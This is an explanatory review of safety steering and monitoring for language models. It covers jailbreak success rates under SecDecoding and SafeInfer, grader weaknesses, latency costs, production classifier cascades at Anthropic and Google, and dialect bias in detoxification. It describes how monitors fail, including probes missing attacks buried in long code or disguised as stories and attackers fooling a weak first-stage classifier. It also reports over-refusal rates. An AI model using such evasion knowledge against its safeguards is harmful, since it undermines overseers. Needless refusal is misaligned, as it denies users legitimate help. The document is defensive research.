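More recent experiments use models that follow instructions, and usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the grader decides that the model failed to refuse or gave a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues tested SecDecoding on 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions, with seven kinds of jailbreak. The pairs of small models steered four larger ones. For three of these, Wang and colleagues chose versions without the usual safety training, or with its effects removed. They also ran SafeDecoding, which uses a single expert. The average success rates over the seven attacks were:

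| Base model | No defence | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 68% | 13% | 1% |
| Qwen2 72B, unaligned | 88% | 79% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B, uncensored | 63% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama 3 70B, uncensored | 90% | 71% | 12% |

The reduction is large for all four models, but the grader only checked for phrases from a list of refusals. An answer that contained one of them counted as a successful defence, and any other answer counted as a successful attack. SecDecoding makes refusals more likely, so it directly increases the use of the phrases being counted. If a model apologised and then gave the harmful instructions anyway, the answer would still count as a successful defence. This could realistically happen because SecDecoding's steering has almost faded by the hundredth token. The grader can also count a vague or harmless answer as a successful attack if it contains none of the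 phrases, so the 100% success rates of some attacks on unsteered models may be too high.

The loss in helpfulness depended on the model. For Qwen2 7B, the average score on Just-Eval, a test in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 rated answers from 1 to 5, fell from 4.34 to 4.32. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed at 64%. Llama 3 8B lost more. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 51.9 to 43.2. Wang and colleagues report that its Just-Eval average fell from 4.363 to 3.795, but the five scores behind the second figure average 4.195, so the drop was smaller than reported. SafeDecoding lowered the same model's Just-Eval average to 2.744 and its MMLU accuracy from 64% to 23%.

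Steering also worked between model families. When two Llama models guided Qwen2, the average attack success rate was about 3% for the 7B version and 5% for the 72B version. The GPT-3.5 results are less reliable because four of the five rows for that model in Wang and colleagues' table, including those for no defence and for SecDecoding, exactly repeat the Qwen2 7B figures. This looks like a copying error, so the table isn't evidence that SecDecoding protected GPT-3.5.

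Banerjee and colleagues tested SafeInfer with a better grader, GPT-4, which judged whether each answer raised ethical concerns. Four AI safety experts checked a random 40% of the answers. The tests covered four models of about 7 billion parameters and six sets of harmful questions, including AdvBench and the team's own HarmEval. SafeInfer cut the average share of harmful answers across the six sets from 30% to 3% for Llama 2, from 53% to 8% for Vicuna and from 57% to 9% for Falcon, but only from 59% to 32% for Mistral.

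Subtracting the harmful copy's probabilities accounted for most of the reduction in harmful answers. Used alone, it lowered Llama 2's average rate to about 4%. The vector of safe examples was much less effective alone, and on HarmEval it raised Mistral's rate of harmful answers from 35% to 46%. Against five jailbreak methods, the full system lowered Llama 2's rate on AdvBench from 29–52% to 0–7%. It was less effective on questions asking for instructions about hazardous uses of technology, where 17% of Llama 2's answers and 46% of Mistral's were still harmful.

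SafeInfer had little effect on ordinary tasks. Llama 2 scored 46.9% on MMLU without steering and 46.5% with it, and its school mathematics results barely changed. Banerjee and colleagues tested for unnecessary refusals with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Llama 2's refusal rate rose from 18% to 20% under SafeInfer and to 80% under SafeDecoding. Mistral's stayed at 5%. A low attack success rate isn't enough to judge a defence, since a model that refused everything would have a rate of zero.

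HarmEval is the weakest of Banerjee and colleagues' six tests because they also used about 100 of its questions, paired with harmful answers, to train the harmful copy. They tested up to 100 questions from each of its eleven categories, which average about 50 questions, so most of the training questions were probably also in the test unless they were removed, which the paper doesn't mention. The paper's tables also give two figures for the same unsteered Llama 2 on HarmEval, 21.6% and 12.7%. But the reductions for Llama 2 were similar on the other five sets, so the overlap can't explain the overall result.

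### Revising a draft, or choosing among several

Token-by-token steering has the disadvantage that the guiding model must judge a text before it is finished. Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, describe a method called DAB that avoids this by revising complete drafts. The base model first writes a continuation, and a scoring function, such as a toxicity classifier, evaluates it. The gradient of that score suggests a replacement token for each position. These suggestions needn't form a readable sentence, so the base model writes the text again and uses them only as a guide. At each position it picks the candidate token j with the highest value of

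zⱼ − w · r · ‖eⱼ − e_b‖²

where zⱼ is the candidate's logit, w is the steering strength, and eⱼ and e_b are the embeddings of the candidate and of the suggested token b. Embeddings are lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together, so a candidate loses more the less it resembles the suggestion. The factor r brings the penalties to the same overall scale as the logits.

After several rounds, the program returns the draft with the best score. Pynadath and Zhang report that DAB met constraints on sentiment, toxicity and required keywords better than earlier methods, with similar or better fluency. However, picking the best-scoring draft also favours drafts that the scoring function wrongly rates as clean. A high final score from the same function is therefore no evidence of safety, and testing whether the revisions helped requires a different grader.

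Chittepu and colleagues tested how much token-by-token steering gains over choosing among complete answers. They trained LARA's helpfulness and harm models on preference labels from BeaverTails and used the combined score, r − λc, either to steer each token or to pick the best of several complete answers. The second method, best-of-N, isn't steering in the strict sense because it doesn't change token probabilities. They tested both methods on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, using 1,024 BeaverTails prompts.

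In July 2026, Chittepu and colleagues reported that best-of-N balanced helpfulness and safety best among the methods that leave the base model unchanged. For Llama, the calibrated penalty λ was 0.6. Without the penalty, the selected answers were highly harmful, and at λ = 2 they were less helpful than at 0.6 but hardly safer. These results come from two 7-billion-parameter graders, one for helpfulness and one for harm.

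The same graders found that all the token-by-token methods made Llama's answers safer but less helpful than the unsteered model's. Controlled decoding was the safest of these methods, and its safety rose steadily as λ increased. ARGS did poorly, which Chittepu and colleagues attribute to its use of a scorer trained only on complete answers. In this experiment, steering every token was worse than using the scores once at the end. If the base model seldom gave a safe answer, best-of-N would have fewer safe answers to choose from, as PPLM's topic experiment showed for rare topics.

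### What the guiding model and the grader share

As the three-token example showed, an insult that both the guiding model and the grader miss is never counted. Adding more prompts doesn't help, because both still miss the same insults. Shared false positives also distort the result, because removing harmless text that both wrongly flag counts as an improvement.

The experiments differ in how much the two sides have in common:

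| Experiment | Source of the guiding model's training | Grader | What they share | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts, toxicity | Civil Comments | Perspective | Definition of toxicity | Yes |
| DExperts, sentiment | Film reviews | Classifier trained on the same reviews | Training data | Yes |
| GeDi, toxicity | Jigsaw's toxic comments | Crowd workers | No model in common | Yes |
| SecDecoding | Examples of refusals | List of refusal phrases | Refusal wording | None in the main results |
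| SafeInfer | HarmEval | GPT-4 | GPT-4 helped select the questions | Yes, on 40% of answers |
| LARA | BeaverTails | Two reward models and GPT-4o-mini | Reward models from the group behind BeaverTails | None in the main results |

Value-filtered decoding, where Llama 3.1 8B was both labeller and judge, has the closest overlap of all.

Overlap in training data doesn't always inflate a score, however. In their sentiment experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the experts on a collection of film reviews called SST-5 and graded the results with a classifier trained on the same collection. When they steered towards positive text from neutral prompts, 94% of DExperts' continuations were positive, compared with 86% for GeDi, whose guide was trained on a different set of reviews. The shared data doesn't seem to explain the gap, because GeDi's results got worse by one or two percentage points when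 Liu and colleagues retrained its guide on SST-5.

The toxicity comparison is similarly reassuring. The retrained GPT-2 had the most direct link to the grader, because it was trained on documents selected using Perspective, but it still did much worse than DExperts. A bias towards text like Perspective's own selection therefore can't explain why DExperts ranked first, and the human raters agreed with that ranking. Neither result rules out a blind spot shared by Perspective and the people who labelled Civil Comments. Both would tend to pass a polite claim that girls are worse at maths, and the 120 prompts in the human comparison weren't designed to bring out such remarks.

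LARA gives the clearest sign that the choice of grader can change a conclusion. The harm penalty had a large effect on the answers that best-of-N selected when the two reward models were the graders, but almost no effect when GPT-4o-mini was. Chittepu and colleagues think GPT-4o-mini is the less suitable grader because it doesn't separate helpfulness from harmlessness well. Its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward models, so both ratings may reflect general quality.

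This explanation is plausible but incomplete. GPT-4o-mini judged the token-by-token methods' answers more harmless as Chittepu and colleagues increased the penalty, so it can detect at least some of the harm in question. The harm model used for selection and the reward model used for grading may instead have learned similar errors from closely related data. The published comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, but human ratings of the answers selected with and without the penalty could.

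Human checks also have limits when harmful answers are rare. In the SafeInfer experiments, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on more than 93% of the sampled answers, so they could have disagreed on up to 7%. For steered Llama 2, the average reported rate of harmful answers was 3%. If half of the possible disagreements were harmful answers that GPT-4 had judged harmless, the true rate would be about twice as high. The reduction from 30% would still be large, but the agreement rate is too imprecise to confirm how few harmful answers remain. Banerjee and colleagues could make the estimate more precise by reporting how often the experts found harm in steered answers that GPT-4 had accepted.

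### Steering compared with further training

In the 2021 comparison, DExperts beat further training. The chance of a toxic continuation was 13% with DExperts and 36% with the retrained model, at nearly the same perplexity. On prompts that always led unsteered GPT-2 to negative text, DExperts produced positive continuations 36% of the time and the retrained model 14%. Liu and colleagues point out that this kind of training can only teach a model what to write. DExperts also had an anti-expert, which was trained on examples of what to avoid.

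By 2026, training had overtaken steering in these comparisons. In tests by Chittepu and colleagues, a training method called Safe-RLHF gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety, according to both the reward models and GPT-4o-mini. Safe-RLHF trains the base model to maximise a helpfulness score while keeping a separate harm score within a set limit. Unlike the clean-text training of 2021, it penalises harmful answers directly. Best-of-N with the LARA penalty came close to SafeDPO, a simpler training method, but the token-by-token methods did worse. The base models had only 3 billion parameters, and no comparison here used a frontier model from 2026, so the gap may be a different size in those models.

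Safe-RLHF, which trains the base model instead of steering it, also learns its harm score from labelled answers, so it too fails to penalise any kind of harm that the annotators overlooked. These errors become part of the base model's weights, whereas a developer can replace a faulty guiding model without changing the base model.

The case for steering is strongest when a developer can't retrain the base model or when later changes have weakened its safety training. Wang and colleagues showed with the uncensored Llama models that a small pair of guides can restore refusals that further training had removed. Banerjee and colleagues tested a milder change, using a technique called ROME to edit individual facts in Llama 2's weights. On NicheHazardQA, a set of questions on subjects such as hate speech and propaganda, the edits raised the rate of harmful answers from 32% to 44%, and SafeInfer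 reduced it to 3%. On some other sets, though, the edited model was safer than the original even without steering.

A company that offers a model through its own service can steer every answer, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without steering.

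## Measurements of the added delay, and how deployed systems limit it

When a company steers its model, users may wait longer for the first word and for each word after that. The service also needs more computation in total and more memory for the guiding models. A method that adds little to one of these can add a lot to another.

*ADTGuard* (2026) measures the delay added by its monitor, a program that scores an answer for risk as the base model writes it but doesn't change the choice of words. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 1,024, the monitor raised the time to the first token from 104 to 127 milliseconds (23%) and the time for each later token from 18.8 to 21.1 milliseconds (12%). It added about 2.4 seconds to the whole answer, and all but 0.02 seconds of that came after the first token.

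Best-of-N selects among complete answers, and it did better than token-by-token steering in Chittepu and colleagues' tests. Unlike that steering, it can add little to the total time, because the base model can write the candidates in parallel, but the user sees nothing until the program has scored the last one. At the unmonitored speed in the ADTGuard test, the first word of a 1,024-token answer would appear after about 19 seconds instead of a tenth of a second.

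### What the extra cost depends on

Processing one token takes a language model roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter. The extra computation for each token, as a share of the base model's own, is therefore about

Σᵢ cᵢ·Nᵢ / N

where N is the number of parameters in the base model, Nᵢ the number in guiding model i, and cᵢ the number of passes that guiding model makes for each new token. The formula assumes that every guiding model stores its results for earlier tokens and processes only the new one. The classifier in the last two rows is hypothetical.

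| Guiding model | Passes per token | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| DExperts, with two experts as large as the base model | 1 each | 200% |
| GeDi, with 345 million parameters, steering GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 2 | 46% |
| Classifier 1% the size of the base model, scoring 200 candidates | 200 | 200% |
| The same classifier, scoring only the chosen token | 1 | 1% |

A tiny classifier that has to score many candidates can thus take as much computation as two full-sized experts, but its weights take up the same amount of memory however often it runs. Each guiding model also needs memory for its stored results, and GeDi needs two sets of these because it processes the text under two codes.

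Extra computation can add little delay, because a graphics processor that handles one token at a time leaves much of its capacity idle. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a safety monitor that took 22.2 milliseconds to process a new token of one answer on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 23.7 milliseconds to process a new token of each of 64 answers at once. The paper divides the second figure by 64 to get 0.37 milliseconds per token, which measures how much work the chip can do, but each user would still wait 23.7 milliseconds for a verdict. A busy service already fills its chips with many users' requests, so the extra computation mostly reduces the number of users each chip can serve.

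The delay also depends on whether the models can run at the same time. In GeDi and DExperts, all the models need only the prefix, so a service could run them on separate chips, and each step would take about as long as the slowest model. FUDGE's classifier can't start until the base model has ranked its top 200 tokens, so each step takes as long as both models combined. Either way, the base model can't continue until it receives the correction. A monitor can instead check one token while the base model writes the next. *HaloGuard 2.0* does this, so it adds delay only when its step takes longer than the base model's. For example, if the base model takes 30 milliseconds per token, a monitor that takes 22 adds no delay.

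### The timings of 2020 and 2021

Liu and colleagues timed continuations of up to 20 tokens from GPT-2 Large on one Nvidia Quadro 6000 graphics processor. Krause and colleagues timed texts of 256 tokens from GPT-2 XL, which is about twice as large.

| Method | GPT-2 Large, seconds per continuation | Relative to unsteered | GPT-2 XL, seconds per token | Relative to unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
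| Unsteered | 0.094 | 1 | 0.060 | 1 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.186 | 2.0 | – | – |
| DExperts, medium experts | 0.240 | 2.6 | – | – |
| DExperts without an expert | 0.248 | 2.6 | – | – |
| GeDi | 0.276 | 2.9 | 0.095 | 1.6 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.334 | 3.6 | – | – |
| PPLM | 25.39 | 270 | 3.116 | 52 |

The GPT-2 that Liu and colleagues retrained on clean text took the same 0.094 seconds as the original, because retraining adds no work when the model generates text.

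PPLM is slow because each of its updates to the hidden states requires a forward and a backward pass through the base model, the largest model in the system. Both teams used ten updates, so each token required more than twenty passes instead of one. Each update starts from the result of the previous one, so extra chips can't run them in parallel.

The two papers report different slowdowns for PPLM, and the difference seems to come from the unsteered timings. PPLM took about 1.3 seconds per token with GPT-2 Large and 3.1 with GPT-2 XL, roughly in line with the models' sizes. Unsteered generation took less than 5 milliseconds per token in one paper and 60 in the other, a gap far too large for model size to explain. Liu and colleagues probably generated many continuations at once and divided the total time among them.

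GeDi's ratios differ partly because the same guiding model adds proportionally more computation to a smaller base model. Its two passes add 46% to GPT-2 XL's computation and 89% to GPT-2 Large's. The measured increases in time were 58% and 194%, so the added computation explains most of the increase for GPT-2 XL but less than half of it for GPT-2 Large. Short texts may account for some of the rest, since the guiding model has to process the prompt before it can start, which adds more time per token over 20 tokens than over 256.

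The added delay also shrinks less than the experts' size does. The small pair of experts has a sixth of the large pair's parameters but added 0.092 seconds, more than a third of the large pair's 0.240 seconds. Every pass has fixed overhead, such as starting each operation on the graphics processor, and *HaloGuard 2.0* reports that this overhead takes up most of the time when its monitor processes a single answer.

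### Doing less work for each token

The most basic way to limit the delay is to avoid processing the same text twice. A reward model that scores 20 candidate tokens at each of 100 steps processes about 100,000 tokens if it starts from the beginning of the text for each candidate. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) uses a one-directional transformer, in which adding a token doesn't change the results for earlier positions. The model can store those results and process only the new candidates, 2,000 tokens in all.

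Scoring every candidate in one pass, as FaRMA does, removes most of the remaining work. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists ARM as another method of this kind. Rashid and colleagues counted FaRMA's calls to the base model and the reward model. An answer took about 53 calls to each on one dataset and 90 to each on another. CARDS, which scores whole segments of text, made fewer calls to the reward model but more than four times as many to the base model, presumably because the base model has to rewrite rejected segments. The base model often requires more computation than the reward model, so making fewer calls to the reward model but more to the base model can increase the total computation.

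Checking less often works better for a monitor, which doesn't need the base model to generate alternatives. *Word Salad Chopper* (2025) uses a small classifier to detect when a reasoning model has begun to repeat itself. One prediction took about 5 milliseconds, while a 7-billion-parameter model took 39 milliseconds to generate a token. Checking every token would therefore add about 13% to the generation time, but checking once every 32 tokens would in theory add only 0.4%. In a safety monitor, the same schedule could let up to 31 unsafe tokens through before the next check.

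#### Reusing the base model's own computation

Probes require the least computation of any monitor. They are small classifiers that take as input the hidden states the base model has already computed. *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) adds a classification head beside the layer that predicts the next token. The head runs in under a millisecond, about 300 times faster than earlier guard models, which are separate language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe using every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

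These savings only partly carry over to steering. A probe can score a token only after the base model has processed it, so comparing 40 candidates can take 40 passes through the base model. A threshold rule like Einbinder and colleagues' can reduce the extra work. The pass that scores an accepted candidate also gives the base model's prediction for the next token, so only rejected candidates require extra passes. Director avoids these extra passes because its classifier head scores the whole vocabulary at once.

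Many recent models also include a small module for speculative decoding, which speeds up generation. The module predicts the next few tokens, and the base model checks them all in one pass. *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) turns this module into a classifier. It appends one to five trained vectors to the text, runs the module on them and passes the module's output to a linear classifier. Training adjusts at most about 20,000 parameters, and the module's stored results for the text are already in memory. The paper estimates, from the number of operations, that each additional classification task adds less than 1% to the computation. But the output is one score for the text so far, so it suits a monitor better than a method that must compare candidates.

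#### Compact guard models

A service that can't access the base model's hidden states needs a separate classifier. Compact guard models classify a whole text in one pass instead of generating a verdict word by word. In a load test, *GLiNER Guard* (2026) measured its GLiGuard model at 194 requests per second, with a median response time of 480 milliseconds and 99% of responses arriving within 900 milliseconds. That is fast enough to check a prompt or a finished answer, but calling such a service after every token would take far longer than generating the text.

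### What developers run in production

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system Anthropic built to guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system uses one classifier for prompts and another for answers. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

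The version that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, needs much less compute. A linear probe monitors every exchange. If its score exceeds a threshold, a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. In a month-long trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

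They compared four designs. A serious vulnerability here means an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Design | Computation, original design = 100 | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
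| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The new safeguard's overhead is 3.5% of the old safeguard's overhead, not 3.5% on top of the base model. If the old safeguard added about 24% to the base model, the new one adds just under 1%. This conversion is rough because the models changed between the two papers.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The summary compares 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older figure was an increase in refusals, measured on a different sample. In the paper's own comparison, the original design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less often than the final one. The attack results also rest on very few successes. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is compatible with the rates for the two intermediate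 designs, so it doesn't prove that the system that uses the least compute is also the most robust.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google uses probes in its Gemini products to detect attempted cyberattacks. Their experiments cover only prompt monitoring. Like Anthropic, they recommend sending uncertain cases to a language model. OpenAI also has a two-stage system, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues. A fast classifier first determines whether the content concerns biology, and only then does a model that uses more compute examine it.

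None of these developers' papers describes a product that steers its answers token by token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues suggest building classifier signals into sampling as future work, so their safeguard apparently didn't do this in January 2026.

### Stopping an answer or redirecting it

One reason to stop an answer rather than steer it is that stopping takes less computation, since a monitor needs only one score at a time. The monitor can also run a few tokens behind the model, and a service can briefly hold back the text to keep users from seeing tokens that haven't been checked.

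Stopping also works well with a first check that takes little computation. The probe in Anthropic's system can be wrong fairly often because its alarms only trigger a more careful check. Steering could work the same way. If two experts as large as the base model ran on only 5.5% of exchanges, the average extra computation would fall from 200% to about 11%, plus the work of processing the existing text whenever they start. SecDecoding and value-filtered decoding already intervene selectively, but their guiding models must still run throughout the answer because their outputs are used to determine when to intervene.

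Wrongly stopping an answer usually harms the user more than wrongly steering it, but a steering error is much less likely to be found. Stopping can cut off a long and mostly harmless answer because of one passage, while steering may change that passage and finish the rest. A refusal is easy to notice, though, so users can complain about it, and a company can count refusals and publish the rate. When steering replaces a word, the user can't know what the base model would have written. Methods such as DExperts shift the probabilities at nearly every step, so there is no comparable rate of interventions to publish.

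### Whether cheaper classifiers make more mistakes

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared the compute and accuracy of classifiers that detect prompts asking for help with biological weapons. They trained separate classifiers that used 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute as the guarded model, and several others that reused its computation. Retraining only the guarded model's last layer gave slightly better results than the 25% classifier and, by their estimate, used about 4% as much compute as the guarded model. A probe that used the highest value reached by a running average of its scores performed between the 2% and 9% classifiers. Another probe, which averaged over the entire prompt, did worse than the 0.6% classifier. Both probes used about 0.1% as much compute as the guarded model.

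So a classifier's accuracy doesn't depend only on how much compute it uses. A probe can use everything the larger model has already computed about a text, whereas a small separate classifier has to process the text itself. The exact compute savings are uncertain, because Anthropic kept its model architecture confidential and the compute figures for the probes and the retrained layer are only illustrative. Another limitation is that the harmful test prompts came from people and programs that weren't trying to fool these particular classifiers.

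Kramár and colleagues show, for prompts about cyberattacks, that averaging a probe's scores over the whole prompt fails when a harmful request is a small part of a long text. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on several other kinds, including prompts with a request placed among large amounts of code. The probe that uses the least compute averages its scores in this way. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others. The probe they selected does this within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result.

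| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 25.5% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 6.7% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 10.1% |
| Averaging probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 11.4% |

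The averaging probe misses nearly all attacks in very long prompts, but a developer who tested only short attacks might well choose it, because the differences there are small. The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor. It does better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on very long prompts and flags fewer harmless security questions, but it misses about twice as many attacks that develop over several turns. It also missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories, compared with 21% for Flash.

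Kramár and colleagues combine all these errors into one score that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Flash had an error of 2.0% and the selected probe 2.6%. Another of their probes had an error of 2.5% in their table, which is higher than both Flash's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's (2.2%), although they write that it outperformed all the language models. Sending the least certain 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. The error bars are wide, so the cost saving is much clearer than the gain in accuracy.

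The ranking of low-compute classifiers can also change with the dataset, so the one that scores best on familiar data may be a poor choice for users who write differently. Zhang and colleagues trained three kinds of probe for the same 9-billion-parameter model on 10,000 prompts in several languages. On new prompts from the same collection, a probe of Google's design was right 80.5% of the time, their own 78.2% and a simple one 74.1%. On another collection, WildGuardMix, their own probe scored 79.0% and the other two scored 69.0% each.

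In the same study, the specialised guard models Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3, each with 8 billion parameters, scored only 74.5% and 67.3% on the first collection. The probes had trained on thousands of examples from that collection, which has its own definition of unsafe, while the guard models were tested without further training, so these scores don't show that large guard models are inaccurate in general.

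There is less evidence about the size of steering models. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, medium experts matched the large ones in toxicity and fluency and took 28% less time. Small experts took 44% less time but were somewhat less fluent. Rashid and colleagues found a clearer loss when they halved the size of FaRMA's reward model. Generation took about 40% less time, but the average reward fell from 1.80 to 1.41. The results may differ because toxicity in online comments is easier to recognise than the quality of an answer.

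A two-stage system can't recover what the first stage misses, because the second stage, which uses more compute, never examines that text. If a first-stage probe flags 95% of harmful exchanges and the second-stage classifier catches 98% of those, the system stops about 93% overall. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that attackers may only need to get the weaker model to classify a prompt as harmless with high confidence.

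False positives can also affect some groups of users more than others. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set their probe and each of their separate classifiers to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary exchanges with chatbots. The probe then caught recorded jailbreaks almost as well as the classifier built from Haiku 4.5, but flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

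## Human ratings and dialect audits of what steering wrongly suppresses

If a guiding model scores one group's ordinary writing as toxic, steering should make the base model worse at continuing that writing. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested this with tweets in African-American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, and with tweets that name minority groups. They applied four methods to GPT-2 medium: PPLM, GeDi, further training on non-toxic comments, and a filter that generated ten continuations and returned the one that PPLM's classifier scored as least toxic. The training data for all four methods came from Civil Comments, excluding disputed comments that between 10% and 50% of annotators had called toxic.

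### The same tweets in two dialects

They first measured each altered model's perplexity on existing tweets, meaning how badly it predicted them. Each tweet in African-American English had a counterpart with the same meaning in what they call White-Aligned English, so a gap between the two can't come from the subject matter. Another set held 1,000 tweets containing at least one of 26 identity words, such as "gay" or "Muslim". They used Perspective to remove toxic tweets, which probably made the test too mild because it also removed harmless tweets that Perspective misjudges as toxic.

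PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-Aligned English and by 4.3 on the tweets with identity words. Even without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on the matched White-Aligned English tweets. When Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's steering strength ω, that ratio rose to almost 400.

To compare GeDi's perplexity with that of the other methods, they set ω to 0.3, because the default of 30 gave nearly infinite values. Perplexity has no upper limit as the probability a model gives a token approaches zero, and GeDi is designed to push some tokens close to zero, so these values don't mean that it writes nonsense at 30. A few such words in each tweet could account for much of the ratio of 400. The ratio shows that strong steering nearly rules out some ordinary words of the dialect, but it doesn't measure how readable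 the steered text is.

Xu and colleagues also had people judge generated text. They gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and generated 30 more tokens for each. Three crowdworkers compared each steered, retrained or filtered continuation with one from unaltered GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity. More than 80% of the crowdworkers found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the prompt than GPT-2's, and every method except further training produced less fluent text.

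Continuations of prompts in African-American English were consistently lower in quality, especially in keeping to the topic. When judging that, annotators preferred GeDi's continuation to GPT-2's half as often for these prompts as for prompts in White-Aligned English. In one example, the prompt was a tweet about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, and GeDi continued it with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors".

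This was a small test. Each comparison used one randomly chosen method, so each method had about a dozen prompts per dialect if each prompt appeared only once. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size. Xu and colleagues argue that crowdworkers often misread African-American English, but they don't report whether the crowdworkers in this test knew it.

### Testing the proposed cause

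Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to a classifier that has learned to associate toxicity with the dialect and with identity words. In their account, annotators who don't know the dialect mark harmless text as toxic, and toxic comments mention minorities unusually often because people direct a lot of abuse at them. The classifier learns these correlations from the labels, and steering applies them to every token. Most of this explanation comes from earlier studies, which vary in how well they support it.

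Experimental evidence suggests that annotators misread the dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that when Sap and colleagues told annotators in 2019 which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators became significantly less likely to call the same tweets offensive. In a 2022 study, also by Sap and colleagues, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African-American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

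In Civil Comments, a high share of the comments about homosexuality are toxic. This supports the claim that abuse clusters around minorities, and better annotators wouldn't remove that correlation.

Several studies indicate that classifiers learn these patterns. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 test by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, who trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found that all five predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for African-American English. Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective scored 27.9% of tweets in African-American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% in White-Aligned English. The two sets of tweets weren't matched in meaning, so part of the gap could reflect what people wrote about.

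*Not Safe for All* (2026) concludes that safety filters for image generators penalise dialect specifically, not unfamiliar text in general. It tests the filters on prompts in five varieties of English, including African-American, Indian and Jamaican English. One filter wrongly flagged harmless prompts in African-American English. The paper also tests prompts with typing errors, to check whether a filter might fail on a dialect simply because it has seen little of it.

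The least certain part of the chain is how much of the damage comes from biased labels. The gap between the dialects grew with ω, as the earlier rule about steering strength and error predicts. But a guiding model trained on correct labels could also misjudge African-American English if the dialect is rare in comments on news sites, and stronger steering would amplify that error too. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the overall rise in perplexity probably comes from the shift from news comments to tweets. This shift could also widen the gap between the dialects, because tweets in African-American English are probably further from news comments than the matched tweets are.

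The tweets with identity words are harder to explain this way, because people who comment on the news often mention gay people and Muslims. The result for those tweets is therefore better evidence of a learned correlation. Researchers could settle the question by correcting the labels, retraining the guiding model on the same comments and repeating the steering experiment. Xu and colleagues proposed better labels but did not test them.

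### When the remaining alarms are mostly false

The same year, Welbl and colleagues examined what Perspective still flags after strong detoxification. They combined three interventions on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters: PPLM, the output filter that chooses among up to four drafts, and training on documents with low Perspective scores. The strictest training filter kept only 22% of the documents. By Perspective's scores, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell as follows:

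| Intervention | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| Training filter and output filter | 8% | 1% |
| All three | 8% | 1% |

PPLM, the only steering method of the three, had the smallest effect when used alone. Adding it to the two filters left both percentages unchanged, though it slightly lowered the average maximum toxicity.

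Welbl and colleagues then had at least three annotators rate each of 300 continuations per setting. They oversampled texts with high Perspective scores, which had become rare, and weighted the results to compensate. The interventions also lowered human ratings of toxicity on average. But among texts that Perspective scored above 0.75, annotators judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and this gap grew with stronger interventions, until most of these texts were false positives.

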